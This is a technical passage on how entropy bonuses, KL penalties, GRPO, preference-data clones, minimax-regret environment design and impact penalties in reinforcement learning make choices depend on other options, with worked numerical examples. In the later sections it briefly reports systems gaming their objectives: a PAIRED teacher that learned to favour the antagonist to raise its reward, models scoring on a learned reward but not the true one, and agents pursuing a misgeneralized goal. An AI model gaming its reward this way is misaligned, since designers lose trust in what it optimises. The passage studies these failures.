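Actions with the same result then count as a single action. If two of three actions lead to one state and the third to another, an ordinary bonus is highest when the agent takes each action a third of the time, which takes it to the first state twice as often as the second. The new bonus is highest when the agent reaches each state half the time. To find out which actions are equivalent, the algorithm trains a network to predict the agent's action from two successive states. If several actions are plausible, it treats them as redundant.

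With this change, the agent reached the goal in the four-room grid. On simulated robots, it improved results when rewards were rare but made little difference when they were frequent. The same idea helped in several Atari games where the agent chose from all possible sequences of two moves, many of which had the same effect.

In the two-door example, the new bonus would make the right-hand room worth 0.5 if all the copies led to the same state. If each led to a different state with the same payoff, the room would still be worth 0.5 + τ log n. The remedy therefore depends on how the designer describes the states, much as Sen's apple example depends on how one describes the options.

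### Fixing the size of the bonus

Mohammadpour and colleagues later studied states that offer different numbers of actions. They prove that the largest possible bonus grows with the number of actions for a broad class of bonuses that includes entropy. A single temperature, whatever its value, therefore gives more weight to randomness in some states than in others.

The growth can prevent an agent from finishing its task. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and at each step the agent can leave or take one of ten loops back to where it started. At a temperature of 0.4, it takes 4.6 loops on average before leaving. Above a temperature of about 0.43, the bonus for choosing among the loops exceeds the penalty for a step, and the soft value becomes infinite.

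Their remedy, which they call a *decoupled* regulariser, divides the temperature in each state by log |A(s)|, the largest entropy possible there. The maximum bonus is then τ in every state with at least two actions. In their toy problem, the probability of ending the task at once becomes 1/3 for every n ≥ 2. The two actions would tie without any bonus, so the remedy stops the preference for options from growing with n but doesn't remove it. In the two-door example at a temperature of 0.1, the right-hand room is worth 0.5 if it holds one copy and 0.6 if it holds two or more, because the first duplicate adds the whole bonus.

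Decoupling also has a drawback within each state. It makes the temperature depend on the number of actions, so the odds between two actions do too. With τ = 2, the odds of A over B are 2:1 on {A, B}, 3:1 on {A, B, C} and 4:1 on {A, B, C, D}. A remains more likely than B, but the policy no longer satisfies IIA.

Decoupling mostly helped in experiments. In one task, agents crossed a grid with several dimensions, with a penalty of 1 per step. More dimensions mean more possible moves, and an ordinary soft agent took extremely long to finish with more than six dimensions, while the decoupled one stayed fairly close to the shortest path. In another task, agents built drug molecules from fragments. Earlier researchers had found soft Q-learning, a method that learns soft action values, too unstable for this task and biased towards large molecules. The decoupled version earned higher median rewards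 than both the ordinary version and a specialised method called a generative flow network, and it found many different high-quality molecules.

Mohammadpour and colleagues also point out that changing the units of a robot's actions should not change its best policy. But measuring continuous actions in feet instead of metres adds about 1.19 to the entropy of each action dimension at every step. The added bonus rewards longer episodes, just as a constant in a learned advantage does when an algorithm treats it as a reward. SAC can adjust its temperature automatically to reach a target entropy, but the usual target depends only on the number of dimensions. If the range of actions is very narrow, the policy cannot reach the target and the temperature rises without limit. Setting the target a fraction of the way from the lowest reasonable entropy to the highest avoids this.

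### An axiomatic case for the bonus

Mohammadpour and colleagues treat the extra value of large menus as a flaw, on the grounds that the strength of the bonus in a state should not depend on how many actions it has. Pitis argues that the extra value can be legitimate. He interprets the bonus as a premium for being able to choose an action instead of having it imposed. His argument starts from four requirements:

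- The agent ranks fixed plans by expected utility when only the environment is random.
- It ranks two plans that begin with the same action by what follows that action.
- The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

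When there are at least three actions and the agent still takes a plain average over the environment's random state transitions, it satisfies these requirements if and only if it uses the softmax policy and the soft value at some temperature, which the requirements do not determine.

The first half of the third requirement gives the softmax policy. The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, and only an exponential function of the differences satisfies this. The second half determines the value of the menu. Removing an action that the agent takes with probability π(a) must lower the value by −τ log(1 − π(a)). For {A, B, C} at a temperature of 2, removing A lowers the value by 2.58 and removing C lowers it by 0.016. For a maximiser, removing A would lower the value by 2 and removing C would not change it.

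The second half also assumes an answer to the question of duplicates. In a room with three identical outcomes, the agent takes each a third of the time. Removing one must therefore lower the room's value by as much as removing any other action that the agent takes a third of the time, which is 0.20 at a temperature of 0.5. Anyone who thinks a copy adds nothing has reason to reject this requirement. Pitis says it is a strong assumption that much of the result depends on, and that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable.

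His informal reason is that an agent in control can still change its mind. If a policy and an outside lottery give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent should like the policy at least as much as the lottery, because it could depart from the policy if it learned something new. This is a good reason to value options that might turn out to differ, but not to value exact copies.

### Flexibility and choice aversion

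Economists have long studied the value of having options. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, modeled people who choose a menu of options now and an item from it later. A person has a preference for flexibility if they always find a menu at least as good as any part of it. They may also strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps showed that, with one further condition, such a person behaves as if uncertain about their own future tastes.

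Suppose a diner will want either soup or salad tonight, with equal probability, and will get 10 from the one they want and 4 from the other. A menu with only soup or only salad is worth 7 on average, but a menu with both is worth 10. Listing the soup twice adds nothing, because the diner will want both copies or neither. An agent can therefore prefer flexibility without preferring duplicates. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, such as a dieter who would rather have no cake on the menu.

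The soft value equals the expected payoff under one particular kind of uncertainty. Suppose each option's payoff includes an independent random amount that the agent learns just before choosing. If these amounts average zero and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, an agent that maximises its payoff chooses with softmax probabilities, and its expected payoff from the menu is the log-sum-exp. At a temperature of 0.5, the random amounts have a standard deviation of about 0.64. The value of 1.05 for the room with three copies would then be correct, because the agent could choose whichever copy turned out best.

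Whether the bonus is an artefact therefore depends on what the agent will learn before it chooses. If the outcomes are identical, their random amounts are equal and the room is worth 0.5. If the policy is fixed after training and receives no new information about the options, it cannot pick the one that turned out well, so the bonus overstates the room's value. The bonus is easier to defend for an agent that keeps learning, but that defence still needs evidence that the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution.

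Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, keep the softmax probabilities but let the value of a menu with n options vary more freely:

V(M) = τ[log Σ exp(Q(a)/τ) − κ log n].

The parameter κ measures *choice aversion*. When κ = 0, this is the ordinary soft value, and adding an option always raises it. When κ = 1, adding a second, equally good option to a menu of one leaves the value unchanged. Setting κ = 1 amounts to penalising departures from uniform choice, a special case of a KL penalty.

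In one of their examples, a student can start work, which leads to one job later, or go to college, which leads to a choice of two jobs. If all the jobs are equally good, and work and college are equally good in the first period, the example has the same structure as the toy problem with n = 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the student goes to college 65% of the time if κ = 0, 50% if κ = 1 and 35% if κ = 2.

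The table compares the value of the right-hand room at a temperature of 0.5 under the different proposals.

| Method | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best payoff, no bonus | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 2.80 |
| Decoupled bonus | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next-state entropy, if all copies lead to one state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
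| Choice aversion, κ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Choice aversion, κ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −1.80 |

Setting κ to 1 removes the effect of duplicates only when every option on the menu has the same number of copies. At a temperature of 2, {A, B} is worth 9.24, and adding a second copy of A raises this to 9.53. The agent also values A alone more highly, at 10. With κ = 1, it wants to add an option only if it would choose that option from the larger menu more often than it would by picking uniformly. It would choose B from {A, B} only 27% of the time, compared with 50% under uniform picking, so it prefers not to add B. It would want B added if κ were below about 0.45. Fudenberg and Strzalecki find some aversion to choice reasonable because choosing takes effort and people make mistakes.

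κ also affects when an agent prefers to decide. Suppose it will receive one of two equally good outcomes at a fixed later date, and can pick one now or in ten steps. At a temperature of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with κ = 0 values choosing at 0.35 if it chooses now and 0.12 if it waits. It would give up some reward to decide early, even though waiting wouldn't change the outcomes or when they arrive. With κ above 1, choosing has negative value, so the agent prefers to put it off.

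### Grouping similar options

If the only problem is that some options are near-copies, like the ten paraphrases and one distinct reply in Pitis's example, a designer can keep the bonus and group those options. In the *nested logit* model, which Pitis recommends for such cases, the agent first chooses a group and then a reply within it. Each group's value is the log-sum-exp of its members' values at the group's own temperature, and the agent applies softmax to the group values at a second, higher temperature.

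The effect of the duplicates depends on the ratio of the temperature within the group to the temperature between groups. At a ratio of 1, the model reduces to ordinary softmax and the paraphrases get 91% of the probability. They get 76% at a ratio of 0.5 and 56% at 0.1. As the ratio approaches zero, the two groups approach equal probabilities.

The same grouping would reduce the value of the room of copies. With a temperature of 0.05 within the room, a hundred copies would add 0.23 to its value, compared with 2.30 at a temperature of 0.5. But this requires deciding which options belong together. Baram and colleagues' method can learn this from the states that actions lead to. Two paraphrases are different texts, though, so they lead to different states, and grouping them requires a separate judgement that they mean the same thing.

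## KL penalties: when value depends on a reference policy

A KL penalty charges an agent for moving away from a fixed *reference policy*. In language model training, the reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where π is the agent's policy and π₀ is the reference. The divergence is zero when the two policies match and infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the reference never takes. Within a state, the odds between two actions don't depend on the other options, provided the reference's own odds between them stay the same. The value of the state does depend on the other options. An entropy bonus makes any extra option raise that value, but a KL penalty can make a poor extra option lower it.

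### The optimal policy and the state value

With the temperature τ as the weight on the penalty, the agent maximises

Σ π(a) [r(a) − τ log(π(a)/π₀(a))].

As with an entropy bonus, the bracket must have the same value for every action at the maximum. If V stands for this value, then

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp((r(a) − V)/τ).

These probabilities sum to 1, so

V = τ log Σ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/τ).

The first formula can be rearranged as r(a) = V + τ log(π*(a)/π₀(a)). Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

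V − τ KL(π‖π*).

V is therefore the objective's maximum, and only π* reaches it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states. In multi-step tasks, the action value Q replaces r.

V lies between the reference's average reward and the highest reward of any option the reference takes. It approaches the highest reward as the temperature falls and the average as the temperature rises. For {A, B, C} at a temperature of 2, V is 8.45 under a uniform reference, and the agent takes A 73% of the time. If the reference takes B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each, V is 8.07 and the agent takes B 87% of the time, although A has a higher reward. The odds of A over B still rise from 1:18 under the reference to 1:6.6 for the agent. This factor of 2.7 depends only on the temperature and the difference between the two rewards. Pitis describes the condition as a generalised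 form of IIA, in which the reference's odds enter as a fixed multiplier.

### Entropy and distance from uniform choice

If the reference picks uniformly from n actions, then π₀(a) = 1/n and

KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(a) log π(a) + log n = log n − H(π).

In a state with n actions, H(π) = log n − KL(π‖uniform). An entropy bonus with weight τ therefore equals a KL penalty with the same weight plus a reward of τ log n in every state the agent visits. If every state has the same number of actions and every episode has the same length, these rewards add up to the same total for every policy, so the two objectives have the same optimal policy.

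The entropy bonus favours states with more actions when the number of actions varies, and longer episodes when the length varies. Suppose that each step has a reward of −0.5, and that one of the four actions ends the task while the other three lead back to the start. At a temperature of 0.5, the entropy bonus can reach 0.69 per step, and the entropy-regularised value is infinite because the bonus from looping outweighs the negative reward. With a KL penalty to a uniform reference instead, the agent leaves with probability 72% at every step.

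Replacing the bonus with the penalty doesn't make a single temperature act equally strongly in every state. Mohammadpour and colleagues point out that the penalty has the same range as the bonus, since it reaches its maximum of τ log n when the policy always takes the same action.

### Adding, copying and removing options

Suppose an option worth 1 stands alone, and the designer then adds an option worth 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the entropy-regularised value rises from 1 to

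0.5 log(e² + 1) = 1.06.

With a KL penalty to a uniform reference, it falls to

0.5 log((e² + 1)/2) = 0.72.

The agent takes the better option 88% of the time in both cases.

The table also shows what happens when the designer copies an option. In the last column, the reference always gives half its probability to options worth 1 and half to options worth 0, split among any copies. When an option is missing, its share stays unused.

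| Menu | Entropy bonus | KL penalty, uniform over the current menu | KL penalty, fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 1, 0 | 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.12 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Duplicating an option doesn't change the value if the reference policy splits that option's probability among its copies, because the copies' terms sum to the original term. If the reference is instead uniform over the current menu, copying the good option raises the value and copying the bad one lowers it.

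When a new option takes a share w of the reference's probability and shrinks all the other shares in proportion, the new value is

τ log[(1 − w) exp(V/τ) + w exp(r/τ)].

The menu's new value is higher than V only if the added option's reward r is above V. Adding an option can therefore lower a menu's value even when that option has a higher reward than some already there.

This can change earlier choices. Suppose another door leads to a single option worth 0.8. An agent that takes the door with the higher value prefers the room when it contains only the option worth 1, but prefers the 0.8 once the designer adds the option worth 0. Pitis's axioms rule out this kind of value, because they require that adding an option never makes a menu worse.

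Removing an option raises the question of whether to rescale the reference's remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the designer doesn't rescale them, the value is

(value with rescaling) + τ log m,

where m is the total probability the reference gives to the remaining options. Since m is below 1, the state loses value. With fixed shares, for example, the lone option worth 1 has a value of only 0.65, because taking it every time means departing from a reference that would take it half the time. If the missing action had 99% of the reference's probability, the loss at a temperature of 0.5 would be 2.30. The agent would give up reward to avoid states where its habitual action is unavailable, even if that action was no better than the others. The odds among the remaining options are the same with or without rescaling, so the difference shows up only in earlier choices.

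### Whole responses and partial responses

For a language model, the options can be whole responses. The optimal probability of a response x is proportional to π₀(x) exp(r(x)/τ), so the odds between two responses depend only on their own rewards and reference probabilities.

The model writes one word at a time, however, and the value of a partial response depends on everything that might follow it:

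V(partial response) = τ log Σ π₀(continuation) exp(r(full response)/τ),

where π₀(continuation) is the reference's probability of finishing the response in that way. The optimal probability of the next word is the reference's probability multiplied by exp(increase in V/τ).

Suppose the reference policy opens a reply with "Yes" or "No" equally often. After "Yes" it always writes a reply worth 0.8. After "No" it writes a reply worth 1 half the time and one worth 0 otherwise. At a temperature of 0.5, "Yes" has a value of 0.8 and "No" has a value of 0.72, so the trained model opens with "Yes" 54% of the time, although the best reply begins with "No". If the worst reply improves from 0 to 1, the value of "No" rises to 1 and the model opens with "Yes" only 40% of the time. The odds of the "Yes" reply over the original good "No" reply are 1.34 to 1 in both cases. Changing the value of a third reply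 can therefore reverse the model's ranking of openings without changing the odds between two other complete replies.

The number of continuations alone does not affect the value under a KL penalty. If the reference replaced the "Yes" reply with ten paraphrases that split its probability and each earned the same reward, the value of "Yes" would still be 0.8. With an entropy bonus in the return, the same replacement would add 1.15 to that value. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the units of text the model chooses from), an entropy bonus adds 5.4 more per token to the return at this temperature than a KL penalty toward uniform choice does, so it strongly rewards length.

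### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for the optimal policy as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/τ) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard method for finding the distribution closest to a posterior among those a model can represent.

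Korbak and colleagues argue that without a KL penalty, maximising reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. Better exploration would not prevent it, and neither would a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't favour variety. They also point to a method that gets similar results by minimising a different divergence, which doesn't correspond to maximising any reward. They conclude that KL-penalised training succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

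The Bayesian reading explains why a poor option lowers the value of a menu. The sum inside the logarithm is a marginal likelihood, the average fit of a hypothesis over all the possibilities it allows. An opening scores worse if the reference tends to continue it badly, just as a hypothesis scores worse if much of its prior falls on possibilities that fit the evidence badly. This is a sensible way to judge what the reference would write, but it is harder to defend as a measure of what an opening is worth to a model that can choose its own continuation.

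Korbak and colleagues also consider strict requirements, such as never swearing. The posterior then removes the responses that break the rule and rescales the reference probabilities of the rest, which keeps their relative probabilities the same. They acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing the temperature. It also doesn't explain why reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

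The formula describes the policy that training would eventually reach, but actual runs may stop well before then. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from the reference. In the results it discusses, the penalty let models score higher on the learned reward at the same distance, but not on the true reward.

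### GRPO's penalty and training without one

GRPO uses a different formula for its penalty. For each sampled answer, it charges

ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π₀(answer)/π(answer).

If the samples come from the current policy, this averages to the ordinary KL divergence. Vojnovic and Yun show that its gradient is different, though, because the algorithm treats the samples as fixed and ignores how changing the policy would change them. Where training settles, the gradient matches that of the reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π), and the policy satisfies

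π(answer) = π₀(answer) / [1 − (score − average score)/β],

where β is the penalty weight.

The average score covers all the answers the policy might give, so the odds between two answers now depend on the others. This happens even without GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. Suppose the scores are plain rewards, the reference is uniform and β is 0.5. If the only answers are worth 1 and 0, the odds favor the better one by 4.2 to 1. Adding an answer worth 2 reduces those odds to 1.8 to 1. With an ordinary KL penalty, they would be 7.4 to 1 in both cases. The change violates IIA but doesn't reverse the ranking, since the better answer stays ahead under either penalty.

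GRPO's penalty also leaves more probability on inferior answers than an ordinary KL penalty does. At the common weight of 0.04, the answer with reward 0 in the two-answer example keeps about 2% of the probability, versus about one part in 70 billion under the ordinary penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that multiplying each penalty term by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's restores the ordinary penalty. If the designer also stops dividing by the spread, the odds between two answers again don't depend on the others.

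Some recent methods, such as DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO for training reasoning models, drop the penalty. The objective then includes only the reward, so the reference no longer affects how much a partial response is worth. The starting model still affects the result, because it determines which answers training samples first and how far the policy has moved when training stops. A model trained this way may closely resemble its starting point, but the objective doesn't reward the resemblance, and further training could remove it.

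### Near-duplicates in preference data

A KL penalty can cancel the effect of duplicate responses when the reference policy splits probability among them, but it cannot correct a reward that duplicates have already distorted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, fitting the reward model to people's choices relies on the assumption that the odds of choosing one response over another do not depend on which other responses are available, and people's choices often violate this assumption.

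Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that the red bus/blue bus problem can reverse a learned ranking. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and each query shows two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. People who like the popular kind split their votes evenly between its two responses, so the three responses get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. The fitted model then gives the less popular kind a higher reward, by log(4/3) = 0.29. If each query shows one response of each kind, the popular kind correctly comes out ahead by log(3/2) = 0.41. People's preferences are the same in both cases, but the reward depends on the menus they saw when the data were collected. The trained agent carries the mistake to every later menu.

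Xu and colleagues prove that in a simple setting with two kinds of response, the popular kind loses if people choose it less often than its share of the responses in mixed queries, which contain both kinds. In a mixed pair, that share is always half. If the language model produces the popular kind 80% of the time, the share in mixed queries of four is about 66%, so the popular kind loses even if people choose it 60% of the time. A model that tends to write what people like can therefore learn to stop writing it. The same failure affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model.

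They also tested a neural reward model on one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges and chose the informative answers about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test comparisons. After training on queries with one concise answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%. The simple theory predicts this, because 70% split three ways is about 23% per informative answer, less than the concise answer's 30%.

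Some methods fail even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the variety of people's preferences, uses the log of the policy's own probability as the reward. If people choose the popular kind of response over the other kind 60% of the time, and there are 10 equivalent responses of the popular kind and 100 of the other, a policy that matches those choices between individual responses gives the popular kind only 13% of the total probability. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour ideas that take many words to express, since there are more ways to phrase them.

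They tentatively suggest converting choices from larger menus into pairs, but the error can remain if the chosen response counts as beating each of the others. In the example with three responses, this gives the popular kind 60 wins and the other kind 80. Asking people to rank all three would give the popular kind 120 wins and the other kind 80.

When people disagree, rewards learned from pairwise choices can still rank two responses differently depending on which other responses are in the dataset. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) examines the standard way of fitting a single reward function to such choices, with a small penalty on large rewards. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate against the others in the dataset. Suppose X beats Y in 60% of comparisons, X beats Z in 70%, and Y beats Z in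 85%. X's win rates against the other two add up to 1.30 and Y's to 1.25, so X ranks first. Adding a near-copy of Z raises the totals to 2.00 and 2.10, so Y ranks first.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of a response barely changes any reward. They prove that the standard method is not robust and propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Near-copies then split one response's weight, much as they can split one option's probability under a reference policy. In the example, X stays first if Z and its copy share a single weight. They prove that the weighted method is robust if similar responses are worth similar amounts to each person and the dataset gives accurate win rates for every pair.

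In a case study, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies to the data changed the standard method's top-scoring topic from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards stayed about the same. Procaccia and colleagues built the dataset to show the effect and make no claim about how common it is in practice. The designer also has to decide how to measure similarity and define the space of possible responses.

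Another remedy is to avoid fitting a single reward function. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in a majority vote. In a simulation with two responses, standard training gave nearly all the probability to the one most people preferred, but adding a third response moved nearly all of it to the other of the original two. The maximal lottery favored the majority's choice both times. It would also choose X in the example above, however many copies of Z were present. It doesn't satisfy IIA in general, because a new response can complete a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. If X beats Y, the lottery picks X, but adding a Z that beats X and loses to Y, all by the same margin, makes the three equally likely.

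Grouping near-duplicates before applying IIA, as the nested logit model does, could also help. Pitis knows of no method for learning from human feedback that does this yet.

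## Objectives built to depend on unchosen options

Some objectives depend on unchosen options by design. Minimax regret ranks options by the most each could fall short of the best alternative. Impact penalties lower an agent's score for making the world different from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Both apply a maximum or an absolute value to a difference, so a third option can change the ranking of two others.

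### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage's paper *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) is the usual source for minimax regret, a rule for choosing without knowing the probabilities. An agent following the rule works out each option's regret in every possible world and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose there are two possible worlds. Option A yields 10 in the first and 0 in the second, and option B yields 4 in both. Option C, which may or may not be available, yields 0 in the first and 9 in the second. The last two columns show each option's average regret if the two worlds are equally likely.

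| Option | Payoffs | Worst regret without C | Worst regret with C | Expected regret without C | Expected regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| B | 4, 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.5 |
| C | 0, 9 | not on the menu | 10 | not on the menu | 5 |

The rule picks A from {A, B} and B from {A, B, C}, which violates condition α. Adding C raises the best payoff in the second world from 4 to 9, so A and B both have 5 more regret there. This raises A's worst regret from 4 to 9, but B's worst regret is in the first world and stays at 6. Expected regret rises by 2.5 for both options, so A's remains lower by 1, and the reversal comes entirely from counting only the worst case. B also has a higher worst regret than C when those are the only two options (5 against 4), so it loses to each of the others in a pair but wins when all three are available.

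An agent that can randomise between A and B lowers its worst expected regret to 2.4 by taking A 60% of the time. When C is also available, the best mix is about 53% A and 47% C, with no B. The expected payoff of that mix is 5.3 in the first world and 4.3 in the second, higher than B's in both. With randomising, adding C no longer makes the agent switch to B, but the odds of choosing A over B still depend on whether C is available.

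In *Regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden (1982) proposed that people choose between two options by comparing them world by world and giving extra weight to large differences. If the weighting were proportional to the difference, the comparison would reduce to expected payoff. Squaring the differences while keeping their signs can make preferences circular. Suppose three worlds are equally likely, and X pays 1, 2 and 3 in them, Y pays 2, 3 and 1, and Z pays 3, 1 and 2. X is 1 worse than Y in two worlds and 2 better in the other, for a total of −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, so X beats Y. By the same calculation Y beats Z and Z beats X, so these comparisons don't settle which to pick from all three. Loomes and Sugden later generalised the theory in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* and showed that a person with such circular preferences need not fall victim to a "money pump", a series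 of trades that ends in bankruptcy.

### Choosing training environments by regret

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often don't know which environments an agent will meet after training. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) treat this as a choice without probabilities. They match training methods to decision rules like those Milnor (1951) compared by their axioms in *Games Against Nature*. Training on random environments amounts to treating every possibility as equally likely, and training against an adversary that minimises the agent's reward amounts to maximising the worst payoff. Their own method, PAIRED, aims at minimax regret.

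PAIRED trains three networks. A teacher builds an environment, such as a maze, and two agents then attempt it. One is the student, which the designer wants to train, and the other is an antagonist, which provides a comparison. The estimated regret is

antagonist's return − student's return.

The teacher and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the student receives its negative. The student cannot affect the antagonist's return in a given maze, so it still ranks its policies by its own return even though the antagonist's is subtracted. The teacher's objective does depend on what the student could have achieved, so the teacher gains nothing from an impossible maze, where both agents fail, or from one that both solve easily.

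Dennis and colleagues prove that the student has a minimax-regret policy if the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium and the teacher and antagonist could not do better by changing their strategies together. The proof treats the teacher and antagonist as one player, which makes the game zero-sum, so the result follows from the minimax theorem.

A student that only maximises reward can therefore make choices that depend on options it never had. Suppose the two worlds above are mazes that look the same to the student. If everyone can use only A and B, then in equilibrium the teacher offers the first maze 40% of the time, so A and B both give an average reward of 4, and the student takes A 60% of the time. If the antagonist alone then learns C, the mix of mazes stays the same and A and B still average 4, but the student's probability of taking A falls to 10%. If that probability were any higher,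 the teacher would gain by offering the second maze more often.

If the student can tell the mazes apart, its regret in the second maze cannot fall below 5, because it lacks C, so the teacher offers only that maze. The student then gets no practice in the first maze, and its policy counts as minimax-regret even if it takes A there only a sixth of the time. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that learning stagnates in this way and propose a stricter objective under which the agent keeps improving in the remaining environments.

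In tests on two difficult mazes designed by people, PAIRED's students succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Students trained against a reward-minimising adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random layouts never succeeded. The adversary could minimise reward by putting the goal out of reach, and random layouts rarely resemble mazes.

The antagonist's return only approximates the best achievable return, and training can exploit the difference. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an attempt to use PAIRED on a simulated robot, in which the teacher changed the resistance of a joint during an episode. The teacher was supposed to test both agents fairly, but it learned to treat them differently because helping the antagonist increased its reward. Other methods don't use an antagonist. *TRACED* (2025) describes a common substitute that averages the positive part of the student's errors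 in predicting its own return.

### Recent results with regret-based teachers

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study agents that competently pursue the wrong goal after training. In their example, a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that heads for the corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for the cheese.

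They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and prove that if at most a fraction ε of the training mazes distinguish the two goals, some policy within ε of the best average return pursues the wrong goal. If mazes that distinguish the goals make up 90% of those the mouse meets later, and pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the return by more than 0.5 in each, the average loss can exceed 0.45. A mouse that can see the whole maze could have zero regret everywhere. A policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret would therefore lose at most ε on any mix of mazes, and a teacher looking for regret would concentrate on any maze where the loss was larger.

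In this setting, minimax regret doesn't make preferences menu-dependent, because a policy with zero regret also earns the most reward in every maze. The guarantee holds only if the teacher can produce the unusual mazes and the reward is correct in them. In experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted the wrong goal better than random training, but they didn't always find a minimax-regret policy.

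*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same division of roles with a single language model. The model writes small programs that serve as training environments, adds a hint to each, and then attempts them with and without the hint. Its reward as designer is the gap between the two returns, which estimates regret, and its reward as solver is for completing the task. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the system scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the strongest method with fixed environments. The system also drew on a large text corpus and a memory of earlier environments, both of which proved important, so regret accounts for only part of the gain. But the regret signal did better than an alternative based on a running average of the solver's performance.

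### Penalties measured against inaction

An agent can cause damage that its reward function doesn't mention, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, propose penalising an agent for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and the reward for action a in state s becomes

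R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / scale.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i after taking a, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ is the penalty's weight. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduces *relative reachability*, a penalty for making states harder to reach. For every state, it compares how easily the agent can reach that state now with how easily it could have reached it after inaction. It then averages the reductions, counting any increase as zero.

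Suppose one action earns a reward of 5 and leaves an auxiliary value of 2, and another earns 4 and leaves 6. The penalty weight is 1, with no scaling. The table gives both actions' scores under each of these formulas and under a plain difference, which adds the auxiliary value left by the action and subtracts the value left by inaction.

| Formula | Inaction leaves 6: first action, second action | Inaction leaves 2: first action, second action |
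|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 1, 4 | 5, 8 |
| Penalty on any change | 1, 4 | 5, 0 |
| Penalty on losses only | 1, 4 | 5, 4 |

With the plain difference, the second action beats the first by 3, whatever inaction would have left. With either penalty, the second action wins if inaction would have left 6, and the first wins if it would have left 2. So with either penalty, the agent's choice between the two actions depends on what inaction would have led to, even though the agent doesn't choose inaction in either case.

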